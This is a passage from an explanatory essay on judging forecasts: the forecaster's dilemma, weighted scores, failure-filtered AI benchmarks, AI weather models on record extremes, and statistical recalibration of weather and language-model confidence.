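Pooling can mislead, as the two islands showed. CAWCR warns that it can bias results toward the most common conditions, such as days with no severe weather. Finley's 28% combines months with very different results. A tornado followed only 6 of his 43 warnings in March, but 8 of his 10 eight-hour warnings in May.

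An AI developer could pool several months of use in the same way. Pooling across model versions is more doubtful, because a new version is in effect a new forecaster. (Both points are inferences from the weather case.)

### The forecaster's dilemma

Most questions about whether a forecast was good come after a disaster. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each for not warning the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

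*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that checking forecasts only after catastrophes is unfair because it rewards forecasters for predicting catastrophe every time.

In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, which accounts for a third of the variance, and random noise. An ideal forecaster knows the predictable part and states it. A second forecaster always states the long-run average, which is zero. A third, called the extremist, adds 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes to the ideal forecast. They drew 10,000 outcomes and computed each forecaster's average error, first for all the outcomes and then for only the largest 5%.

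| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster across all outcomes but the best on the largest 5%, where squaring the errors gives the same ranking.

An outcome usually gets into the top 5% because its predictable part and its noise were both high, and nobody can forecast the noise. These outcomes average about 2.06. Their predictable part averages a third of that, or 0.69, so the ideal forecast is too low by about 1.37. The extremist's forecast averages 3.19, which is too high by only 1.13. The ideal forecaster would do better on extremes if there were less noise, so the problem is worst for events that are hard to predict.

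Even careful services sometimes select cases by outcome. The National Hurricane Center uses the critical success index to compare its forecasts of rapid intensification (a rise in a storm's winds of at least 30 knots in a day) with those of computer models. Cangialosi and colleagues give this comparison for storms that did intensify rapidly in 2023–25, so wrongly predicting rapid intensification for another storm wouldn't lower a model's score. The center's forecasters scored higher than the models. In the eastern Pacific, their forecasts for these storms were still too low overall, so exaggeration probably doesn't explain their higher scores there.

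A year with many extremes can also make good forecasters look bad. Three of the five Atlantic hurricanes in 2025 reached Category 5, the highest category. The center's two-day forecasts of storm strength had an average error of 13.7 knots, missing the official target of 10. But a simple reference forecast based on past storms had errors up to 90% larger than usual, so the center's skill relative to that forecast stayed near its record high.

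### Why grouping by forecast is safe

The earlier example of Ben shows how this problem affects probability forecasts. He said 60% on 20 days and 10% on 80, and he was perfectly calibrated, so it rained on 12 of the 20 days and 8 of the 80. If we look only at the 20 days when it rained, his average forecast was 40%, so he seems to have been 60 points too low. On the 80 dry days his average forecast was 15%, which seems 15 points too high. Someone who said 100% every day would look perfect if we checked only the wet days.

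If we group Ben's days by his forecast, both errors disappear. Calibration requires only that, among days with the same forecast probability, the event happens at that rate, so a calibrated forecaster can still appear biased when we group days by what happened.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, works through this for supermarket sales. Let *r* be the forecast average number of sales of an item and *s* the number sold. If the forecasts are calibrated, then the average of *s* over all items with forecast *r* is *r*. Going the other way requires Bayes' theorem:

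average *r* given *s* = ∑ *r* P(*s* given *r*) P(*r*) / ∑ P(*s* given *r*) P(*r*)

(Tichy uses integrals because the forecasts are continuous.) This need not equal *s*, because it depends on P(*r*), how common each forecast is. A small luxury car dealer that sold ten cars in a day had almost certainly forecast fewer, while a supermarket that sold ten cartons of orange juice had probably forecast more. The clearest case is an item that sold nothing. Nobody forecasts negative sales, so every such forecast was too high, however good the forecaster.

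Evaluators can also safely select cases by anything the forecaster knew at the time, such as season or region. If calibration is bad in one of these groups, the forecaster could have done better. The hurricane tables cover only disturbances that forecasters chose to mention, but this is safe because they chose before knowing what would happen.

Grouping cases by outcome is still useful for computing AUROC, which is a fair measure of discrimination because it includes both the cases where the event happened and those where it didn't.

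### Scores that give extremes more weight

Someone who cares mostly about floods may want a score that gives them more weight. The obvious way is to multiply the penalty by some number *w* whenever a flood happens. But this makes the Brier score improper. If the forecaster believes the chance is *q*, the best probability to state becomes

*wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*)

If floods count 10 times as much as non-floods in the score, a forecaster who believes the chance of a flood is 1% scores best by saying 9%. The earlier calculation of the wet bias used the same formula. If only the floods count, the best-scoring forecast is always 100%.

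Weighted scoring rules solve this by attaching the weight to the question instead of the outcome. They need a forecast that gives probabilities for the whole range of outcomes, such as every possible amount of rain. For each threshold *z*, let *F*(*z*) be the forecast probability that the amount will be no more than *z*. A standard score, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds. A weighted version multiplies each by a weight *w*(*z*) chosen in advance:

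score = ∫ *w*(*z*) [*F*(*z*) − 1(*y* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*

Here *y* is the amount that fell, and 1(*y* ≤ *z*) is 1 if it was no more than *z* and 0 otherwise. Setting *w*(*z*) high for large amounts and low for small ones emphasizes floods.

Dry days still count under this score. Suppose rain exceeds 100 mm on 1% of days. One forecaster gives a 1% chance of this every day, and another gives 90%. On the flood days alone, their Brier scores for that threshold are 0.98 and 0.01, where lower is better, so the second forecaster looks much better. Over all days, the scores are 0.01 and 0.80, so the first does much better.

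Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scoring rules as a sound way to emphasize extremes, but they see no obvious equivalent for forecasts that give only a single number. They also point to a theorem in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which suggests that tests of whether two forecasters differ work better with an unweighted score. Weighting also can't make up for a small sample, such as a record with only three floods.

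### Benchmarks made of failures

Some AI benchmarks consist of questions that earlier models got wrong. Applying the forecaster's dilemma to these benchmarks is an inference, since Lerch and colleagues write about weather and economics. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If we keep only the 200 questions it got wrong and ask them again, the model gives the same wrong answers with 80% confidence, and its calibration error rises to 80 percentage points.

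That example is extreme because the model's confidence never varies. A calibrated model whose confidence does vary makes most of its errors when it is unsure. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions at each of five confidence levels, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. It makes 2,500 errors, but only 100 of them at 90%. Its average confidence across all its errors is 34%, so keeping only the errors would produce an average gap of 34 points between confidence and accuracy.

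*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes the best-known benchmark of this kind, which has 2,500 very hard academic questions. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess.

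Phan and colleagues then asked eight models for answers and their confidence in them. The models got 3% to 13% right, with calibration errors of 73 to 89 points. These are root-mean-square errors, which give more weight to large gaps. On that measure, the model with five levels of confidence would score 41. Phan and colleagues say the low accuracy is partly by design, but they take the calibration errors as a sign of hallucination.

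Selection could explain a large part of these errors, but the models were probably also overconfident before anyone filtered the questions. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions the models would get wrong, and about 13,000 succeeded, or nearly one in five. A calibrated model that is wrong that often can be at most about 81% confident on average, and no more confident than that on the questions it gets wrong. Selection alone could therefore produce an error of at most about 81 points, and only if the model gave every question the same confidence. The four models named above had errors of 83 to 89 points. The 81-point ceiling is rough, because reviewers later discarded most of the 13,000 questions and may have kept those on which the models were unusually confident.

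The other four models in the results took no part in the filtering, and their calibration errors were 73 to 87 points. This is evidence against selection as the whole explanation, but its strength depends on how similar the models are. Suppose a second model, also calibrated at 80%, answers the 200 questions that the 80% model in the earlier example got wrong. It would get 160 right and still look calibrated if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, but it would get none right and also show an 80-point calibration error if they always made the same mistakes. Models trained on much the same text probably fall somewhere in between.

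SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, used a weaker filter. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) kept a question if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Suppose each of the four models is 80% confident in its answers and right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. About 59% of questions would pass the filter, and each model would get about 66% of those right, so the filter would create a gap of only 14 points between confidence and accuracy. If the models made the same errors, the gap would again be 80 points, because they would all be wrong on every question kept.

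Wei and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. First, they asked four models to state their confidence as a percentage, and all four overstated it. Second, they asked each model the same question 100 times and counted how often its most common answer appeared. For o1-preview, this frequency roughly matched its accuracy. The questions and the model were the same in both tests, so the filter can't by itself explain why o1-preview's stated confidence was too high while its answer frequency was about right.

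Models are also overconfident on unfiltered questions, such as the hardest ones in LifeEval, the test about ages at death. Their confidence on those questions exceeds their accuracy by about 25 points. The gaps on Humanity's Last Exam are much larger, but the two tests differ in too many ways for us to attribute the difference to filtering.

### When the answer key is wrong

A filter that keeps the questions models fail also collects questions with wrong answer keys, because a correct answer to such a question is marked wrong. Suppose 3% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models fail 15% of the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, the filter keeps all 30 with a wrong key and about 146 others, so the share of wrong keys rises from 3% to 17%.

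These numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in practice. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. They compared models on the original and corrected versions of the questions without images. The last column covers only items where they had changed the question or the answer.

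| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Calibration error, all questions | Calibration error, changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 39% | 55 → 46 | 70 → 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56 → 49 | 74 → 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 56 → 46 | 70 → 28 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30% → 38% | 66 → 57 | 79 → 44 |
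| Grok 4.1 | 20% → 29% | 73 → 63 | 83 → 47 |

Corrections lowered the calibration error by 7 to 10 points overall, and by 29 to 42 points on the changed questions. The models' average confidence across all questions barely changed, so the improvement came almost entirely from marking more of their answers correct. Much of the apparent overconfidence on the changed questions came from errors in the test.

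The corrections may somewhat favor the models' answers, because Zhai and colleagues used models to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen improved no more than its rivals did.

None of these seven models existed when contributors filtered the questions, yet their calibration errors on the corrected test were 32 to 63 points. Filtering can't explain why the models' errors differ so much on the same questions. Before correction, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking both got 30% right, but their calibration errors were 55 and 66 points.

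We don't yet know how much of the remaining error is due to selection. To find out, someone would have to collect the models' confidence on all the submitted questions, including the ones they got right, and check calibration before applying the filter.

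## AI weather models outside their training climate

Weather researchers can run that kind of check because they archive every forecast and the weather that followed. Many forecasts now come from AI models, and meteorologists verify these forecasts with the methods described so far, including on weather more extreme than any in the training data.

### How AI weather models learn

A physics-based model solves equations for how air moves, warms and cools. An AI weather model is a neural network fitted to past weather, usually to ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead from its current state. To forecast several days ahead, it runs repeatedly, each time on its own last output. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points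 out that AI models generally also get their starting conditions from physics-based systems, so forecasting still needs physics-based models, though in a different role.

Earlier AI models give a single forecast. Training them to reduce the squared error pushes that forecast toward the average of the possible outcomes. Some newer models produce ensembles. Google DeepMind's GenCast turns random noise into a forecast, so runs that start from different noise end in different but plausible weather. As with a physics-based ensemble, the share of runs with rain gives the chance of rain.

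Several of the best-known experiments tested only single forecasts, so they measure the size of errors and not calibration. A single forecast of 38°C can be two degrees off, but it includes no probability to check.

### Good on average

AI weather models perform very well on average. According to *Beyond the record* (2026), they took only a few years to match or beat leading physics-based systems on standard benchmarks. Several AI ensembles also match or beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on benchmarks for probabilistic forecasts.

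AI ensembles have done well on dangerous storms too. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three AI ensembles, including GenCast and another DeepMind model, on 178 tropical cyclones, using the continuous ranked probability score. The AI models in operational use beat the European centre's physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than worldwide.

A good overall record on cyclones can hide weak performance on a rare type of storm. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, but not for the few storms that turned suddenly.

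### Taking the strongest storms out of the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether an AI model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025). They retrained the model FourCastNet after deleting every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. Because a smaller training set might itself worsen the forecasts, they also trained a control version with a quarter of the data deleted at random but the strong storms kept.

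They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, starting each trained copy from 51 slightly different initial conditions. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the storm's pressure fell below 970 hPa, the mark of a Category 5 storm in this dataset, in almost all 255 forecasts from the control version, though about a day late. In all 255 forecasts from the version trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

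The results for the other storms were similar. But the version trained without strong storms was about as good as the others at forecasting ordinary global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong ones. A developer who looked only at the global scores would have found nothing wrong, and Sun and colleagues note that the forecasts also contained no sign of the problem.

The experiment measured storm strength, but the researchers could also have drawn a conclusion about probabilities. None of the runs for Lee reached Category 5, so someone who used the share of runs as a probability would have given a Category 5 storm a 0% chance, and a single such storm is enough to prove that forecast wrong. The researchers chose the test storms by their outcome, which is unfair to any forecaster, but the control version was tested on the same storms and did much better.

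Two further versions were trained without strong storms from just one ocean, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They still had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, so the model must have learned something from storms in other oceans. Winter storms outside the tropics, whose pressure can be just as low, didn't help, probably because they get their energy differently and so have a different relationship between wind and pressure.

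### Dubai's rain

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. According to ERA5, an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours across a box 100 km wide. The most that box had received in the training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined AI forecasts of the storm in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. DeepMind's GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead, while FuXi predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead.

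GraphCast could have extrapolated from weaker storms in Dubai, or it could have learned from stronger storms of the same kind elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. To test this, they trained the finished model further on data that capped the rain from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm but left Dubai's own record unchanged. The model's forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, whereas the cap should have made no difference if it had been extrapolating from Dubai's record. It still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

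The University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth publicised this line of work in October 2026 under the headline *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*. The headline is true of events that are unprecedented in one region but have happened in another. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm of rain for five of the strongest storms of this type in 2020–2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm.

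Sun and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to smoothing. Training penalises a model twice for putting heavy rain slightly in the wrong place, once where the rain fell and once where the model put it, so the model learns to produce blurred forecasts with lower peaks. The Dubai result also concerns only one storm, which ECMWF's physics-based model forecast fairly accurately too. These were single forecasts without probabilities.

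### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested far more cases in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). For every land cell on a global grid outside Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for each calendar month in 1979–2017. They then looked for cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke those records. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. A single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so the number of independent events is far smaller.

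One study compared HRES, ECMWF's main physics-based forecast, with three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) and operational versions of the first two. Most of the AI models had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times when all cases were included, but HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time for record-breaking events. The AI models forecast too few records, and the further a heat record exceeded the old one, the more they underestimated it.

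The average error can't show this, because heat records made up only about one in 1,100 cases in 2020. If the squared error were ten times larger on those cases than on the rest, the overall average would rise by less than 1%.

### Winning on average and losing on records

Part of this pattern can arise even when two forecasters have the same information. Suppose temperature, measured in standard deviations from normal, follows a bell curve. Eva's forecasts vary as much as the temperature does and have a correlation of 0.9 with it. Finn copies her forecasts but multiplies each by 0.9.

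| | Typical error, all days | Average forecast on days that reach 4 | Typical error on those days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.45 | 3.60 | 0.59 |
| Finn | 0.44 | 3.24 | 0.86 |

Finn is slightly better overall, because Eva's forecasts are a little too extreme. When she forecasts 4, the temperature averages 3.6, which is what Finn forecasts. But on the hottest days his error is much larger than hers. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, because we chose those days by their outcome.

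A model trained to reduce squared error resembles Finn, and a single run of a physics-based model resembles Eva. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the real models. HRES forecasts records much more often than the AI models do, which helps it when researchers look only at records that occurred. The AI models do better on scores that penalise false alarms more heavily. The study split the scores into components and found that all the models contained similar information and that miscalibration explained most of the differences in ranking.

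Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the dilemma. They compared HRES and GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, regardless of what then happened. They also varied the threshold for predicting a record and counted hits and false alarms. HRES did better on both tests. Finn would have beaten Eva on the first test and tied with her on the second, because they rank the days identically. So shrinking forecasts toward normal probably isn't the whole explanation.

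By contrast, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative models in most settings, even at thresholds as high as past records. It converts each model's single forecasts into the best probabilities they can support, much like relabelling Cara's forecasts, and scores those probabilities. The studies use different tests, and it isn't clear which is right about how much information the single forecasts contain, but the larger errors on records are not in dispute.

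### Probabilities for record-breaking weather

Later tests contradicted Zhang and colleagues' expectation that AI ensembles, which learn from the same data, would have similar trouble with records. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that AI ensembles forecast extreme heat over land, including record-breaking heat, better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in every region and at every range they considered. The AI ensembles were better calibrated for extreme temperatures and missed fewer records, even when compared with a statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble. *Beyond the record* also found that AI ensembles did better than leading physics-based systems for most variables and ranges, even beyond local records.

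An ensemble can forecast records well even if its average forecast never reaches one. Suppose the record is 40°C and the ensemble's forecast for tomorrow is a bell curve centred on 38°C with a standard deviation of 1.5°C. The best single forecast is 38°C, which would miss every record on days like this. The ensemble gives a 9% chance of a record, and if it is calibrated, we should expect about nine records in 100 such days.

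These results don't contradict the experiment with the deleted cyclones, because local records are an easier test. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, notes that a local record need not be unprecedented in a global training set. A record for one place and month may be ordinary weather somewhere else or in another month, whereas FourCastNet's altered training data had no tropical storm of that strength anywhere.

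An ensemble can also score better than others without being calibrated. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) checked ranges that should contain the temperature or rainfall 90% of the time. They used forecasts for 2022–2024 from GenCast, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM, which combines AI with physics. The ranges for five days ahead were generally too narrow. The problem areas differed by model. For example, GenCast's temperature ranges were poor over the Andes and India, while those of AIFS-ENS were poor over central Africa.

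The ranges contained the outcome even less often when the temperature or rainfall was in the top 5% for the place and date. This result calls for caution because Asch and colleagues chose those days by their outcome. In a stable climate, a forecaster who always gave the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of past weather would be right 90% of the time, but never on days above the 95th percentile.

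### A winter forecast and the ocean

*Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (Antonio, Strommen and Christensen, 2025) is the clearest study of calibration outside training conditions. GenCast learned to predict weather 12 hours ahead, and its designers meant it for forecasts of up to about two weeks. Antonio and colleagues started 20 runs on November 1 of each year from 2004 to 2024 and continued them to the end of February.

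The ocean strongly affects a whole winter's weather, but GenCast doesn't simulate the ocean, so someone has to supply its temperature. They tried two ways:

- In the first set-up, they took how much warmer or colder than usual each part of the ocean was on November 1, and kept that difference constant all winter.
- In the second, they supplied the ocean temperatures that actually occurred.

For each place, they then checked the stated chance that the winter would not be among the coldest third. With the November differences held constant, GenCast was overconfident, especially when it gave a low chance. SEAS5, ECMWF's physics-based seasonal system, was better calibrated. With the real ocean temperatures, GenCast's points on the reliability diagram lay very close to the diagonal, closer than SEAS5's.

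The second set-up isn't a true forecast, because nobody knows on November 1 how warm the ocean will be in January. It also supplies much of the information needed to predict air temperature over the sea, since the water largely determines the temperature of the air just above it. In the tropics, the correlation between forecast and observed temperature was 0.62 in the first set-up, 0.88 in the second and 0.74 for SEAS5. The two set-ups used the same model and winters and differed only in the ocean, so the missing information about the ocean accounts for most of the overconfidence.

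A likely cause is that all 20 runs were given the same ocean, so their spread reflected only uncertainty about the atmosphere. If uncertainty about the ocean adds an equal amount of variance, the real standard deviation is 1.41 times that of the ensemble. The ensemble would then give a 2.3% chance to temperatures at least two of its standard deviations below the average, when they actually occur 7.9% of the time. The relative error would be largest for rare outcomes, which fits the errors at low probabilities.

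Antonio and colleagues did not correct either system for systematic errors, although seasonal forecasters usually do, so they can't say which would be better calibrated after correction. GenCast had also trained on weather up to 2018, though never on forecasts this long. The diagram pools many places, but 21 winters is still a small sample.

Similarly, developers may test a language model's confidence with the right reference document already in the prompt. If users' documents are outdated or missing, that test resembles the second set-up and can't show that the model is calibrated in use.

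### Independent comparisons

Researchers chose their own data, dates and scores for most of these studies, which is one reason the results disagree. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) describes an October 2025 workshop where more than 200 experts discussed the problem. They noted that many AI systems train on the same scores that meteorologists use to judge them, so the choice of score can shape the forecasts. Some scores lead to forecasts that are too smooth, and others lead to forecasts with too much rain.

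After the workshop, researchers planned WP-MIP, a comparison of AI and physics-based models on a shared global dataset. It is meant to cover extremes and tropical cyclones, check whether forecasts are physically consistent, and keep training and test data separate. It is also meant to pay particular attention to Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions, which global studies often neglect. WMO said results would begin to appear in June 2026.

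In ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, teams submit forecasts every week for weather that hasn't happened yet, so no model can have trained on the outcomes. They forecast temperature, air pressure and rainfall a few weeks ahead, giving the probability that each variable will fall in each fifth of its usual range. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) explains that the organisers compute skill from the ranked probability score, relative to a forecast that gives each fifth a 20% chance.

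In the first season of ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, from September to November 2025, MicroDuet came first for every variable and every forecast range. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), by the MicroDuet team, reports that it beat corrected physics-based forecasts from six weather agencies, a combination of those six, and the systems of 34 teams. According to ECMWF's *AI Weather Quest* (2026), the organisers scheduled a webinar on the first year's results for September 24, 2026, and intend to continue the contest as a long-term benchmark.

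This contest tests stated probabilities, unlike the comparisons of single forecasts. But its skill score combines calibration with resolution, so the winner may not be the best calibrated. One season also has only about 13 weeks of forecasts.

The reference forecast has the same weakness as the one for the seasonal outlooks. Suppose warming has raised the share of weeks in the warmest fifth of the old range to 30%, with 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% in the progressively cooler fifths. A forecaster who repeats those five numbers every week, knowing nothing about the particular week, has a skill of about 8%. *S2S-JEPA* (2026) uses the contest's score to test another AI model. To keep warming from counting as skill, it removes the warming trend from both forecasts and observations of temperature before scoring them, as Antonio and colleagues did. Neither study can therefore show whether an AI model's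 probabilities keep up with a warming climate.

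## Correcting confidence before and after release

When a weather service finds a consistent error in its forecasts, it can correct them without changing the model. It compares old forecasts with what happened, fits a rule that would have improved them, and applies the rule to new ones. AI developers can do the same with a model's confidence. In both fields, the rule only describes the cases used to fit it, so the hard part is choosing those cases and knowing when they are out of date.

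### Model output statistics

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes several kilometres wide, so it can't represent the small valley where an airport sits. Since the late 1960s the US weather service has dealt with this by a method called model output statistics (MOS). NOAA's *What is MOS?*, from the agency that runs the National Weather Service, takes its definition from Glahn and Lowry (1972), who described finding a statistical relationship between the quantity to be forecast and the variables a model predicts. It works like this:

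1. Archive the model's forecasts for a place, traditionally for at least two years.
2. Pair each forecast with the observation that followed.
3. Use regression to find which predictors help and how much weight each should get. The candidates include the model's forecasts, recent observations, and the geography and climate of the place.
4. Apply the resulting equation to each new forecast.

If the model is usually 2°C too warm at the airport on clear nights, for example, the equation subtracts about 2°C when the model forecasts a clear night. For rain, the observation is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't, so the equation gives a probability even though the model gives only an amount. Dallavalle (2020), a retired supervisory meteorologist, reports that in January 1972 a MOS rain probability for the contiguous United States replaced one that forecasters had made by judgment.

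An ensemble also needs a correction to its spread, because its runs typically agree with each other too closely. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (2005), replace the separate runs with a bell curve:

mean = *a* + *b*₁*X*₁ + … + *b*ₘ*X*ₘ
variance = *c* + *dS*²

*X*₁ to *X*ₘ are the forecasts from the *m* runs, and *S*² is the variance among them. The first line corrects the average and gives more weight to the more useful runs, and the second corrects the spread. The value of *d* will be large if the runs disagree more on days when the forecast turns out worse, and near zero if their disagreement is unrelated to the error, in which case every day will get the same spread. The researchers chose the coefficients that gave the best continuous ranked probability score on past forecasts.

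The correction was tested on two-day forecasts from a five-run ensemble over the Pacific Northwest. Corrected ranges that should have contained the outcome two-thirds of the time did so 65.9% of the time for air pressure and 68.6% for temperature. The correction could also narrow the range. At one airport in British Columbia, the five runs spanned 13.1 hPa, while the corrected range spanned only 4.6 hPa and still contained the observed pressure.

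### How much of the past to use

Gneiting and colleagues fitted their correction to a sliding window of 40 days, so each new day of data replaced the oldest. A shorter window lets the correction follow changes faster because less of the data is out of date, but it also makes the correction noisier because there are fewer cases to fit.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a model's temperature bias drifts by 0.02°C a day as the season changes, and its individual errors scatter around that bias with a standard deviation of 3°C. The service averages the errors in the window and subtracts that average from the next forecast.

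| Window | Error from chance | Error from old data | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.95°C | 0.11°C | 0.96°C |
| 40 days | 0.47°C | 0.41°C | 0.63°C |
| 100 days | 0.30°C | 1.01°C | 1.05°C |

The error from chance is 3°C divided by the square root of the number of days. The error from old data is the drift since the middle of the window. The best window here is about 35 days, but it would be about 22 days if the bias drifted twice as fast, so a service needs some idea of how fast its bias drifts to choose well.

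A 40-day window also contains very little rare weather. If heavy rain falls on 1% of days, most such windows will contain none. A window that ends in early June contains mostly spring weather, but the service will use it to forecast summer.

*High-resolution Calibrated Probabilistic Hourly Precipitation from a Deterministic Forecast* (Hamill, 2026) deals with both problems by combining four 60-day windows. The first covers the most recent 60 days, and the others cover periods roughly 10–12, 12–14 and 22–24 months earlier, so the correction uses both recent forecasts and forecasts from the same time of year. Hamill trains a separate version for each month.

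A correction can use only data that somebody has stored. The company had kept several years of its model's rain forecasts but not its humidity forecasts, so Hamill had to take humidity from a government model. AI developers can make the same mistake. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, the study of the text model Laya, the logs held probabilities rounded to four decimals, so many very small ones appeared as zero. The best correction for one group of questions varied by almost a factor of two, depending on what the researchers replaced those zeros with.

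### When the model changes

A correction fitted to an old model can make a new model's forecasts worse. Suppose the old model was 2°C too warm and the new one has no bias. The old correction still subtracts 2°C, so the corrected forecasts are 2°C too cold. If the correction is refitted over a moving 40-day window, half the error remains after 20 days. A MOS equation that nobody refits keeps the error as long as it is in use. In 2019 the US weather service withdrew an ensemble-based MOS product, last updated in 2009, instead of updating it.

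A service can avoid the wait by making reforecasts. It runs the new model on past dates, using only observations from before each date, and compares the results with the weather that followed. It can collect years of forecasts this way much faster than by issuing them live, including forecasts of storms too rare to appear in a few months of testing. The resulting record differs somewhat from the one the model would build up in live use, because reforecasts for older dates start from fewer and poorer observations. Reforecasts also take a lot of computing, so a service may make them for only some dates or spread the work out. ECMWF produces "on-the-fly" reforecasts alongside its live forecasts, and its *Detailed model description* lists May 13, 2026 as the date of the first ones with its latest model.

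Services also run the old and new models side by side. ECMWF declared that latest version ready for implementation in September 2025 and planned further rounds of testing before an April launch. The new version ran in parallel with the operational one, and users could get its forecasts from February 18 (ECMWF, *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase*, 2026). ECMWF told all users they must test the new data, since many feed it into their own programs. The new version went live on May 12 (ECMWF, 2026), after users had nearly twelve weeks to compare the two.

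Both models forecast the same days, so neither can look better because it had easier weather. But twelve weeks from February to May can't show how well the new model forecasts summer thunderstorms, which is one reason to have reforecasts as well.

The weather case suggests that AI developers could use both methods. They could run a new model on archived questions whose answers are known, and send a sample of users' questions to both the old and new models before switching. But a new language model may have trained on the archived answers, a problem physics-based weather models don't have, and its record would then look better than its performance on new questions.

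### Rules for correcting an AI model's confidence

The most common correction for AI models is temperature scaling. A model that chooses between options first computes a score *z* for each, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number *T* before the conversion:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / ∑ⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Temperature scaling raises each of the model's original probabilities to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives four options 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%. With *T* = 2, the probabilities become 64.7%, 16.7%, 11.8% and 6.8%. A *T* above 1 lowers confidence in the top answer and a *T* below 1 raises it, but neither changes the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same. The developer takes questions with known answers and picks the *T* that maximizes the joint probability of those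 answers.

With only two options, temperature scaling raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. For *T* = 2, a 90% probability has odds of 9, which become 3, or 75%, while 50% stays at 50%. It therefore can't make the correction for a changed base rate, which multiplies all the odds by the same number. Platt scaling, a slightly more flexible method, can do both:

new odds = *k* × (old odds)ᵃ

For Laya's questions with twelve options, the best fit had *a* = 0.25 and *k* of about 0.64, which lowers a confidence of 99.9% to about 78%. Such a drastic correction was needed because only 82% of the 184 answers in this group with at least 99% confidence were right.

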